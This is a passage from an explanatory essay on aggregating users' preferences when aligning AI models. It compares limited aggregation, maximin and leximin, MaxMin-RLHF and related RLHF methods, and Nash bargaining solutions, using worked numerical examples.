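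Hart replies that no version of limited aggregation can satisfy Weak Additivity. If the same four groups are paired differently, with the death against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs, the groups from the first ward win both comparisons. Whatever the hospital does in the combined case will contradict one set of separate decisions. Defenders therefore gain nothing by accepting the first horn, and should reject any version that leads to it. Hart thinks this rules out several existing proposals, including Steuwer's.

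Hart also thinks defenders can give up Weak Additivity. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position, because players affect one another's value. Hart argues that claims interact too, since a death claim changes whether finger claims matter. He treats Weak Additivity as a default that should be overridden only for a good reason, and he counts relevance as such a reason.

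This makes the second horn easier to accept, but it has a practical drawback. A developer who decides on two features of an assistant separately may reach the opposite result from one who decides on them together, even with the same users and utilities. Limited aggregation then needs a further principle for deciding which decisions belong together.

### Approximating the rule in training

A developer with a utility estimate for each user could filter out trivial claims before adding up the rest. The developer would pick a reference policy and score every other policy by the total relevant gains minus the total relevant losses from switching to it. A gain is relevant if it is at least half the largest loss, and a loss is relevant if it is at least half the largest gain.

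| Reference policy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| B | −50 | 0 | −80 |
| C | −60 | 80 | 0 |

Each row gives ordinary scores that training could maximise, but the winner depends on the reference. If the system currently uses A, the developer would move to C, then, with C as the new reference, to B, and stay there. In the three-group example, this procedure would cycle endlessly from the first group to the second, to the third, and back to the first.

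Another approximation is to maximise the total while limiting how much any one user can lose:

maximise Σᵢ uᵢ(π) subject to bᵢ − uᵢ(π) ≤ d for every user i

Here uᵢ(π) is user i's average utility under policy π, bᵢ is that user's benchmark, and d is the largest permitted loss. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each user a multiplier μᵢ, which is never negative, and to train the policy to maximise

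Σᵢ uᵢ(π) − Σᵢ μᵢ (bᵢ − uᵢ(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. A user's multiplier μᵢ rises while their loss exceeds the limit and otherwise falls towards zero. Each user's utility has an effective weight of 1 + μᵢ, so training gives more weight to users whose losses are too large.

With benchmarks of 9 for majority users and 7 for minority users, and a limit of 3, policy A in the running example exceeds the limit because each minority user loses 6. Of the other two policies, B has the higher total, 780. A policy that can randomise raises the total to 796 by using A's style for 40% of answers and B's for the rest. Each minority user then averages 4 points, a loss of exactly 3. Each minority user's multiplier is then 0.8, which raises their weight to 1.8, where A and B have equal weighted totals. To rule out A's style, the developer would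 have to apply the limit to every answer instead of the average.

The limit also has to be achievable. If it were below 1, no mixture of the three policies would satisfy everyone, and some multipliers would keep rising.

Even an achievable limit is cruder than the relevance test, because it doesn't depend on how much other people would gain. A limit of 3 would let the developer take 3 points from each of ten users to give a tenth of a point to each of 301 others, which the relevance test would forbid. The same limit would rule out policy D, which the relevance test allows because each majority user gains so much.

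A developer could narrow the gap by letting the limit vary. If claims must be at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim, the limit could be twice the largest gain any user gets from switching away from a reference policy. With B as the reference, the limit for A would be 2 points, which rules A out because each minority user loses 5. The limit for D would be 14, which allows it. But a single user with a large gain would raise the limit for the whole policy, and everyone else's trivial gains would then count towards the total.

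## Putting the worst-off user first

Voorhoeve's rule gives extra strength to the claims of people who are badly off, but enough comparable claims can still outweigh theirs. Maximin rules this out by picking the option whose worst-off person does best. In the running example, the lowest utility is 1 point under policy A, 6 under B and 7 under C, so maximin chooses C.

Maximin compares options only by the utility of the worst-off user. Suppose the developer finds a version of C that raises fifty majority users to 8 points and leaves everyone else at 7. The lowest utility is still 7, so maximin ranks the two versions equally. Leximin breaks such ties. It lists the utilities under each option from lowest to highest and ranks first the option with the higher number at the first place where the lists differ. Here that is the 51st place, where the new version has the higher number.

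Leximin also selects C, because a minority user with 6 points under B has less than anyone has under C. The complaint rule selected B because it compares how much people lose, whereas leximin compares only how much they end up with.

On the outweighing test, no number of benefits to better-off people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. But if the person who loses is still better off than someone who gains, a single tiny benefit to the worse-off person can outweigh a very large loss.

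### Reasons for the priority

Rawls gave priority to the worst off when judging the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and other major institutions. These institutions shape people's lives from birth, and few can opt out of them. He argued that they should allow inequalities in income and wealth only if the least advantaged benefit. He put equal basic liberties and fair opportunity ahead of this rule, and he measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth, not by utility. In 1974 he wrote that he did not intend maximin, the rule of favoring the worst off, for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Choosing an assistant's writing style seems closer to the doctor's decision than to designing a constitution.

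The economist Peter Hammond proposed a more general reason in 1976. His equity condition concerns a choice between options x and y that affects only two people, Ann and Bob. If

u_Ann(y) < u_Ann(x) < u_Bob(x) < u_Bob(y)

then x is at least as good as y. Ann is worse off than Bob either way, so her gain takes precedence over his loss, whatever their sizes. Leximin is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies this condition, ignores who has which utility, and prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

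Applying the condition repeatedly can justify extreme trades, even though each application involves only two people. Suppose ninety users have 9 points each and one has 1. One of the ninety loses 7 points, and the worst-off user gains 1/900 of a point. The user who lost now has 2 points and is still the better off of the two, so the new outcome is at least as good. After the same change is repeated for the other eighty-nine, ninety users have lost 7 points each and one has gained a tenth of a point. Anyone who accepts every step and ranks options transitively has to accept that this final outcome is at least as good as the first.

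Leximin does better than the complaint rule in some of Parfit's cases. When everyone faces 100 days of pain, it favours helping everyone over helping Blue alone, because then nobody suffers for more than 90 days. It does no better in the case of extreme agony. The single person would be slightly worse off than any of the million, so leximin requires helping that person and leaving the million to suffer.

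### Why leximin has no exact score

The maximin score W is the smallest utility. Leximin over continuous utilities can't be written as a score, even for two people.

Suppose a function W reproduced leximin's ranking. For every number x between 0 and 1, leximin ranks the outcome (x, 3) above (x, 2), so W must score (x, 3) higher, leaving a gap between the two scores. If y is larger than x, leximin ranks (y, 2) above (x, 3), so the gap for y lies above the gap for x. Every gap contains a fraction, and because the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so W cannot exist.

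With a finite menu of options, a sum of steeply concave utilities can reproduce leximin:

W = −(e^(−ku₁) + e^(−ku₂) + … + e^(−kuₙ))

Let δ be the smallest difference between any two unequal utilities on the menu. The formula gives leximin's ranking whenever k is greater than ln(n)/δ. If we list both options' utilities from lowest to highest and cancel the terms they share, then at the first difference the worse option has a term at least e^(kδ) times as large as any term the better option has left. The better option has at most n terms left, so when e^(kδ) is greater than n, their sum is smaller than that one term.

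In the running example, this guarantees the right ranking when k is above 4.6, although C already overtakes B at about 2.2. The required steepness depends on the number of users. With k fixed at 5, B would beat C again if there were still ten minority users but more than about 1,500 majority users.

Steep curves also make training difficult. At k = 5, a small gain to a minority user under policy A counts about 10¹⁷ times as much as the same gain to a majority user, so training gets almost no signal from the majority. The usual alternative is to work in stages:

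1. Find the highest level t that every user can reach at once.
2. Find the users who cannot rise above t without pushing someone else below it, and fix them at t.
3. Maximise the lowest utility among the remaining users, and repeat.

If the policy can randomise and each user's utility is an average over the policy's answers, every round fixes at least one user's utility level, so the procedure ends. For a language model, however, each round could mean another training run, and an error in the first level affects every later one.

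A method that takes less computation is to choose a target level and train the policy to bring everyone up to it. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which treats max-min training as one end of a family of aggregation rules, shows that if the target is close to the best achievable minimum, the trained policy's minimum will be too.

*SPA* (2025) approximates a related kind of staged optimisation for language models, which maximises harmlessness first and then helpfulness among the most harmless options. Its order of priorities is fixed in advance, whereas under leximin the order depends on the policy, because helping one user can make another the worst off.

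### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to groups of annotators. They maximise

the minimum, over all groups g, of [average of r_g(prompt, answer) − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)]

where r_g is a reward model for group g, and the KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities. Under their assumptions, the distance between its parameters and those that would fit one group alone is at least

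ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the answers' features. If there are two groups with 90% and 10% of the data, this lower bound is nine times as large for the minority. A further theorem shows that the trained policy also falls short of the policy that would be best for the group alone, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

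The theorem explains why pooling is risky for small groups, but it doesn't show that maximin is the right remedy. If two groups have different ideal policies, no shared policy can match both, not even one trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

The method first sorts annotators into groups. This requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no demographic labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Every annotator joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, and each reward model then trains on its own members' comparisons. These two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. To train the policy, the developer alternates between finding the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that group's score.

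Finding the lowest score requires comparing numbers from different reward models. Preference comparisons don't show how well off anyone is, so they don't determine where each model's zero lies. If each group's best policy scored zero in the running example, the method would choose B, because it would minimise the largest shortfall from each group's best policy. It would also choose B if zero were each group's worst policy or its average over the three policies. To choose C, the developer needs evidence that 7 points for a minority user and 7 for a majority user represent the same level of well-being.

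### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences were compatible.

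The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. The training data included 60 simulated users, and the clustering step put them all in the correct groups by the fourth round. The table gives results for one of the three pairs of groups. A win is an answer that GPT-4, judging on that group's behalf, preferred to the original model's answer.

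| Training method | Majority: reward model accuracy | Minority: reward model accuracy | Majority: win rate | Minority: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
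| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 2:1, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than random guessing would. MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority with almost no loss for the majority. But its reward models appear to have learned from an even mix of the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF led by 8 points for the second group, and by only 2 and 3 points in the other two pairs. The tests used 50 prompts, so gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

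### Small groups and scarce data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served them worse as their share of the data shrank. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when it made up about 20% of the data. The objective still gave the worst-off group priority, but with so little data the developer had no reliable estimate of what that group wanted.

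To fix this, they use shared features of answers, as Park and colleagues do, but with a separate set of weights for each group instead of each user. The error in a group's reward model then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just the group's part of it. In another film review test, with a 1% minority, the minority's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when training on the true preferences.

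The results were mixed on a set of school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. With a 5% minority, the new method scored 0.29 against 0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with larger minorities, by 0.32 to 0.28 at 15% and 0.30 to 0.27 at 20%. Both tests were designed so that the groups shared a preference, for short reviews in one and correct answers in the other, which suits a method built to find common ground.

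Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated how much extra data a developer using maximin needs to identify the worst-off group. The number of comparisons that guarantees success grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands apart from the next, so halving Δ raises the number about sixteenfold. Their analysis treats the worst-off group as the one whose scores favour particular answers least strongly. But adding a constant to all of a group's scores can change which group scores lowest without changing how strongly that group favours any answer. The lowest-scoring group can therefore be equated with the group with the mildest preferences only for a particular choice of zero. If the zero is badly chosen, training could favour the group with the mildest preferences.

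When the groups are already known, a developer can skip the clustering. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, proved limits on how far a policy trained on finite data falls short of the best achievable result for the worst-off group. In their example, half the population gets utilities of 1, ½ and 0 from three options, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Each option wins half of its pooled comparisons, and the three totals are equal, but maximin picks the middle option, which gives everyone ½. The guarantees assume known group membership and honest feedback.

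*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also recommends keeping groups' preferences separate during reward learning, but leaves adaptive clustering and deployment to future work. Rawat lists MaxMin-RLHF as one of the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and cautions that some links between these methods and social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

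### Large sacrifices for tiny gains

The main moral objection to maximin and leximin is that they allow any loss to better-off people for the smallest gain to the worst off. If a new policy gave each majority user 100 points and each minority user 6.99, both rules would still rank C higher, because it gives everyone 7.

Rawls discussed a similar objection, that it seems extraordinary for a billion dollars of gains to the better off to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He replied that he did not intend his principle for such abstract possibilities, because just institutions tie people's prospects together and such choices would not arise. That is a reasonable defence of a principle for whole societies, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the available policies depend on what training produces, and choosing between them may involve this kind of trade.

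Another reply is to treat very small differences between the worst-off users as ties and let the total decide, but this can produce cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent. Suppose differences of up to 0.1 points count as ties, and three policies have minimums of 7.00, 6.92 and 6.84, with totals that rise in that order. The second policy beats the first and the third beats the second because their totals are higher, but the first beats the third because their minimums differ by 0.16.

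A guaranteed minimum avoids the cycle. The developer could discard every policy that leaves anyone below 5 points, then choose the one with the highest total, which is B. This still gives the worst-off users some protection and prevents enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. But it is no longer maximin, and someone has to justify the threshold to users who end up just above it.

A defender of leximin could instead accept this result when the stakes are high. If the worst-off person lacks something essential, such as urgent medical care, even a small improvement may matter more than any luxury for others. This is a plausible defense, but only when small numbers represent serious needs. It doesn't justify giving up 90 points of other users' convenience to add a hundredth of a point to someone else's.

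### Errors, extreme users and exaggeration

If the worst-off user gets 0 points under every policy, maximin ranks all the policies equally. Leximin can still rank them because it breaks the tie by comparing the scores of the next-worst-off user. But if one policy raises the worst-off user to 0.01, leximin ranks it first even if everyone else falls to 0.02.

Measurement errors can have the same effect. Suppose one majority user truly gets 9, 8 and 7 points from policies A, B and C, but the developer's estimates are 9, 0 and 0. The lowest estimated utility is now 1 under A and 0 under B and C, so maximin switches from C to A. Each minority user drops from 7 points to 1 because the developer misjudged one majority user's utilities.

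Such errors become more likely as the number of users grows. If a hundred users all have 7 points and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest estimate will average about 4.5. The user who looks worst off may be the one whose points were most underestimated.

A dishonest user could cause the same switch on purpose. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that people can gain by misreporting their preferences to MaxMin-RLHF. In their example, two annotators judge two answers:

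| | First annotator | Second annotator | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a, true utilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer b, true utilities | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Answer a, if the first annotator exaggerates | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer b, if the first annotator exaggerates | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When the annotators report honestly, the system chooses a. If the first annotator pretends that a is worthless to her, the system chooses b instead, and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The second annotator, now truly the worst off, drops from 0.5 to 0.375.

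Summing utilities rewards exaggeration too, so this is not a reason to return to sums. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single strategic annotator can almost destroy average utility under a method designed to maximise it. They also proved that, with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method (one under which nobody ever gains by misreporting) achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility in the worst case. As a compromise, they propose taking the median of annotators' weights on each feature, which is approximately strategyproof under further assumptions. But this method still aims at average utility, and in the running example the median would reflect the ninety majority users and not the ten minority users.

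A simpler safeguard is to maximise the average utility of the worst-off tenth instead of the single lowest utility. In the example with one false report, the lowest ten estimates average 1 under A, 5.4 under B and 6.3 under C, so the rule still selects C. However, it lets gains to some people in the worst-off tenth offset losses to others. In a population of a million, that tenth contains 100,000 people, and small gains to most of them could outweigh a terrible loss to one. The developer could also look for evidence other than people's own reports, for example by testing whether users understood the answers.

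### Protecting groups or individuals

MaxMin-RLHF protects the group with the lowest average, which may not protect the worst-off person. Suppose a policy gives 8 points to every user except one of the ten minority users, who gets 0. The minority's average is 7.2, so maximizing the lowest group average favors this policy over C, where everyone gets 7, while maximizing the lowest individual score favors C.

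This matters for equal standing, since the tenth minority user can't be expected to accept her loss just because people with similar preferences did well. Clusters based on preferences also may not match the groups that are poorly served, because two people can want the same kind of answer but differ greatly in how much they depend on getting it.

When users are divided into smaller groups, each group's average conceals fewer badly served people, but there is less data to train each group's reward model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses losses for individual participants as well as for groups, but sets aside how to estimate preferences. A developer who wants to protect individuals has to decide whose preferences to spend money on learning.

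Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October 2026, addressed that decision. In their setting, an AI model predicts how each person would judge pairs of answers, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the predictions with human labels. They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels standing in for their preferences, so it measures representation in the training data, not well-being. Their method estimates a person's utility by comparing the model's predictions with those of other AI models. It then repeatedly buys the label with the largest value of roughly

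expected reduction in error × person's priority weight × (person's current utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

When ρ is 1, a user's current utility doesn't affect how much a label counts, but when ρ is −5, an equally informative label counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 70% accuracy as for someone at 90%. The researchers proved that if one allocation of labels has the highest minimum utility, a sufficiently negative ρ selects it. This applies the finite-menu result to a choice of training data.

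Tests of the method used simulated people from several regions. In the African dataset, collecting human labels for 20% of comparisons raised average utility from 81.9% to 90.4%, and the average for the worst-represented tenth of people from 77.1% to 87.5%. Collecting the same number of labels at random gave 85.5% and 81.8%, respectively. These results used ρ = 1. Across the four main datasets, lowering ρ to −5 raised the average for the worst-represented tenth by only another 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points when everyone had the same priority weight.

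Giving priority to a chosen group had a much larger effect. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points but lowered both the overall average and the average of the worst-represented tenth. Setting ρ to −5 reduced those losses. Prioritizing a chosen group can therefore take feedback away from badly represented people outside it.

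Most of these differences faded after training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied how strongly the objective favoured the worst-represented people and then trained a policy, each measure of how well the policy predicted the preferences of people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings. Choosing informative comparisons scored at least 0.37 points higher than choosing them at random. In these tests, helping the worst-represented people depended more on finding where the AI's predictions were wrong than on how strongly the objective favoured them.

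## The Nash product and other bargaining solutions

Maximin and the summed objective rank policies by what people end up with. Bargaining theory also takes into account each person's fallback, which is what they would have if the group failed to agree. Nobody has a reason to accept an option that leaves them worse off than their fallback, and the theory is meant to identify a fair agreement among the remaining options.

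### Nash's four conditions

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who either agree on an option or take the fallback. Both obey expected utility theory, and they may agree on a lottery between options. Nash set four conditions for a solution:

1. No available option is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
2. If the two people are in identical positions, they gain equally.
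3. Changing the units or the zero point of one person's utility scale makes no difference to the choice.
4. Removing options that the solution doesn't select makes no difference either, as long as the fallback stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the option x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two people's utilities at the fallback. This is the Nash product.

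To prove this, we use the third condition to choose scales on which both people have 0 at the fallback and 1 at the option with the highest product. No available option can then give them a total above 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. In a larger problem that includes every pair of utilities with a total of at most 2, both people are in the same position, so by the first two conditions they get 1 each. Removing the extra options brings back the original problem, and by the fourth condition the solution is still (1, 1).

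The result extends to larger groups, with one factor for each person. In the running example, suppose that everybody's fallback is to have no assistant, which is worth 0 points. A product of a hundred numbers is unwieldy, but its logarithm is just the sum of their logarithms:

| Policy | 90 majority users | 10 minority users | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 × ln 9 = 197.75 | 10 × ln 1 = 0 | 197.75 |
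| B | 90 × ln 8 = 187.15 | 10 × ln 6 = 17.92 | 205.07 |
| C | 90 × ln 7 = 175.13 | 10 × ln 7 = 19.46 | 194.59 |

B wins, but if the policy can randomise, as Nash's lotteries allow, the best agreement uses A's style for 28% of answers and B's for the rest. Majority users then average 8.28 points and minority users 4.6, which is 1.4 points less than the minority gets under B.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's fourth condition with one about new opportunities and derived a different solution for two people. Roughly, if new options let one person do better whatever the other gets, and the other's best possible result stays the same, the first person shouldn't end up worse off. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could have had.

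In the running example, the largest possible gains are 9 points for a majority user and 7 for a minority user. Using B's style for seven answers in eight and C's for the rest gives everyone 87.5% of their largest gain. The number of majority users doesn't affect this result, so many small gains can't outweigh one large loss, as they can under the Nash product.

### A sum in another form

The Nash product still adds up benefits, but on a logarithmic scale, because the option with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. Moving from B to A adds ln(9/8), about 0.118, for each majority user and subtracts ln 6, about 1.79, for each minority user. It therefore takes sixteen majority users to outweigh one minority user, compared with six under a plain sum. With ten minority users in the channel, A would beat B once there were 153 majority users.

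The one exception is an option that leaves somebody with no gain over the fallback. The product is then zero, and no benefit to others can make up for it. But even a tiny gain removes this protection. If A gave each minority user a thousandth of a point instead of 1 point, 74 majority users would be enough to outweigh one minority user.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) test whether people prefer the Nash product or the utilitarian sum. They call the Nash product contractualist because it models an agreement, though they acknowledge that it is equivalent to a sum of logarithms. The two rules also often select the same option. When they generated random choices between three proposals affecting three equal groups, the rules disagreed only about 17% of the time.

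### From the total to the worst off

The logarithm is one of many curves that a developer could apply to utilities before adding them:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

If g is a straight line, W is the utilitarian sum. If g rises more and more slowly, W is prioritarian, which means it gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off but still adds the results.

Park and colleagues use exponential curves to combine reward models:

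W(u) = (1/α) × ln[(e^(αu₁) + … + e^(αuₙ)) / n]

At α = 0 they define W as the average, and as α falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the lowest utility. Their family doesn't include the Nash product. Zhong and colleagues use powers instead:

W(u) = [(u₁^α + … + uₙ^α) / n]^(1/α)

This gives the average at α = 1 and again approaches the lowest utility as α falls. At α = 0, they define W as the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the Nash product with a fallback of zero. In the running example, both families move from A to B and then to C:

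| Curve | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | α from 0 to about −0.11 | α from about −0.11 to −2.2 | α below about −2.2 |
| Powers | α from 1 to about 0.44 | α from about 0.44 to −14 | α below about −14 |

A developer who picks α therefore picks the policy, and users' comparisons can't determine which value is right. At any finite α, both families also allow enough small gains to outweigh a large loss, as long as everyone stays above zero. Only maximin, the limiting case, rules this out for the worst-off person.

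The Nash product resembles prioritarianism with a logarithmic curve, but the curve applies to how much people gain over their fallback rather than how well off they are. Someone who would be comfortable without an agreement may gain only a little from it. An extra unit of utility for that person has a great deal of weight in the Nash product but little under prioritarianism.

Like a sum, all these rules give the same score if two people swap positions (and, for the Nash product, fallbacks), but each treats people equally in a different sense. A sum gives every point the same weight, whoever receives it. The Nash product gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in people's gains, so a 1% rise in one person's gain roughly cancels a 1% fall in another's. A prioritarian rule gives the same weight to equal benefits for people who are equally well off. Maximin assures everyone equally that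 they will have priority if they are worst off. None of these provides the justification to each person that equal standing requires.

### Comparing benefits between people

If the developer records the minority's utilities in units a tenth of the size, the numbers for A, B and C rise from 1, 6 and 7 to 10, 60 and 70, although nothing has changed for the users.

| Rule | Original winner | Winner after rescaling | Comparison the rule needs |
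|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | The size of one person's gain against another's loss |
| Maximin | C | A | Whether one person is worse off than another |
| Smallest largest complaint | B | C | The size of one person's loss against another's |
| Nash product | B | B | None between people, but a fallback for each person |

The rescaling changes the result under the sum because the minority's losses now look ten times as large, and under maximin because the majority now looks worst off. It doesn't change the ranking under the Nash product because it multiplies every policy's score by the same number.

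This is an advantage when utilities are inferred from people's choices. The units of a reward model fitted to one person's comparisons depend partly on how consistently that person chooses. A hasty annotator gets a narrower range of scores than a careful one who cares just as much. Summing the scores would give the hasty annotator less influence for that reason, which the Nash product avoids.

The same property means that the product doesn't reflect real differences in what people have at stake. If the minority users depended on the assistant to take their medicine correctly, their stakes might be ten times as large, yet the choice would still be B. Critics of Harsanyi's theorem who doubt that anyone can compare well-being across people may welcome this, but it should count as a drawback for anyone who thinks that a serious harm matters more than an inconvenience.

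The product also depends heavily on the fallback. If majority users can switch to another assistant worth more than about 3.5 points to each of them, while minority users still have no alternative, A has the higher product. B then offers the majority a fairly small gain over that alternative, so the extra point from A increases their gain by a larger proportion. This makes sense as a prediction of real negotiations, where people with good alternatives can hold out for more. But it needs a defence as a standard of fairness, since it lets minority users do worse because they have nowhere else to go.

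One way to avoid asking about alternatives is to use each person's lowest available utility as the fallback, a version Park and colleagues mention. In the running example, the fallbacks would be 7 for majority users and 1 for minority users. A and C would each leave one group with no gain, so B would win. But if the developer also considered policy D, which gives minority users nothing, the minority fallback would drop to 0. A would then count as a one-point gain for them and beat B. As with the complaint rule, adding a policy that nobody selects can change the result.

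A better starting point might be an actual answer, such as a plain refusal or the current system's answer. The developer could include it in the comparisons and estimate each person's gains over it directly, but would still have to explain to users why it is the right starting point.

### Learning each party's rewards

The multi-party version of RLHF designed by Zhong and colleagues keeps a record of which party made each comparison. A party can be one person or a stakeholder group. Their method has three steps:

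1. Estimate a separate reward function for each party, using a small set of features that all parties share.
2. For each party, keep every reward function that is still plausible given the comparisons.
3. Score each policy by the lowest Nash product it could have under any combination of these reward functions, then select the policy with the highest score.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic, so that a policy doesn't win just because there is too little data to reveal its faults. With high probability, the selected policy falls short of the best Nash score by no more than a constant times

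C* × √[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of comparisons per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of original features, r is the number of shared ones, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Four times as many comparisons would halve this bound. More parties can also help, because they all provide evidence about the shared features. Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for the average and for the worst-off party, so by this measure none of the three objectives is harder to learn than the others.

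The remaining term, C*, measures how badly the comparisons cover the best policy, for whichever party has the poorest coverage. Suppose the developer knows all the utilities in the running example except what minority users get from B and C, which could be as little as 1 point. On the pessimistic estimate, minority users get 1 point from every policy, so A wins. Caution about thin data can therefore favour the majority's policy if nobody has properly tested the alternatives on the minority.

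The Nash product is meaningful only if every party's average reward is positive, so the method adds a fixed constant to all rewards. This constant doesn't affect predicted comparisons, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy wins. In the running example, adding 4 points to everybody's utility changes the winner from B to A. As the constant grows, the Nash product ranks policies more like a sum does, so a developer who chooses a large constant to ensure that average rewards are positive removes most of the difference between the two methods.

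The list of parties also matters, because each party has equal weight whatever its size. If the majority and the minority are one party each, the products are 9 for A, 48 for B and 49 for C, so C wins. Splitting the majority into two parties changes the products to 81, 384 and 343, so B wins. Zhong and colleagues leave the list of parties to whoever uses the method. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem by raising each group's utility to a power that reflects its size, so larger groups count for more.

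Some parties may have preferences that no reward function can represent, such as preferences that form a cycle. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preferences on each pair of answers and look for a randomised policy that no other policy beats. This is close to Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after Nash's work on games and doesn't use the Nash product.

The evidence so far comes from theorems and small simulations. In the main simulation, 24 artificial parties with three kinds of preferences judged nine possible actions in three situations. The method came closer to the best Nash score than either fitting each party separately or pooling everyone's comparisons. Pooling still fell far short even when every party had equal weight and plenty of data. This supports keeping the parties' data separate, but nobody has yet shown that the full method is practical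 for a large language model.

### Approximating an agreement

An AI agent in a new situation rarely knows everyone's utilities, and it may not have time to find out. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent approximate the agreement well-informed people would reach, using as much effort as the case deserves. Their idea of agreement is much closer to Nash's than to Scanlon's, because they define a contract as an arrangement that self-interested people join because each expects to do better than with their best outside option.

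The most demanding method is to bring people together to negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly. Levine and colleagues suggest several cheaper substitutes:

- In simulated bargaining, the system models the interests of everyone affected and works out what they would agree to.
- In universalisation, it imagines what would happen if everyone acted on the same rule, and uses the result to decide whether to permit the rule.
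- With stored welfare weights, it adds up benefits using weights from an earlier agreement.
- With rules, it applies a simple standard that stands in for the result of past bargaining.

Rules are cheap and usually good enough, but they can fail in cases that their makers didn't foresee. A sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles probably shouldn't stop a doctor who arrives at an accident in an ordinary car. To decide when a rule is good enough, the system would choose the method m that maximises

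expected value of [Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method selects, Δuᵢ is person i's gain over the fallback, and C is the cost of using the method. Simulated bargaining is worthwhile if it raises the expected product by more than its extra cost.

Before applying the formula, the system has to exclude arrangements that leave anyone below the fallback, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number. Subtracting a cost from the product also makes the comparison depend on the units of utility again. Suppose a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6, and simulated bargaining gives them 3 each, for a product of 9, at an extra cost of 2. Bargaining scores higher, 7 to 6. If we record one person's utility in units twice as large, the products fall to 3 and 4.5, and the rule scores higher, 3 to 2.5.

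Large groups make this worse. For the hundred users in the running example, the product under B is about 10⁸⁹, so any realistic computing cost would be negligible next to it. Replacing the product with a sum of logarithms would solve both problems, because a change of units would then add the same amount to every method's score. The developer would still have to decide how much computing cost a given improvement is worth. Levine and colleagues offer their formula as only one way to make the idea precise.

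### What the experiment tested

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting existing language models, without training a new one. They wrote stories in which somebody could break a rule, then asked DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini whether it would be right to do so. The main test had 240 stories about AI agents. In half of them, breaking the rule would do little harm and greatly benefit everyone involved, while in the other half it would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party.

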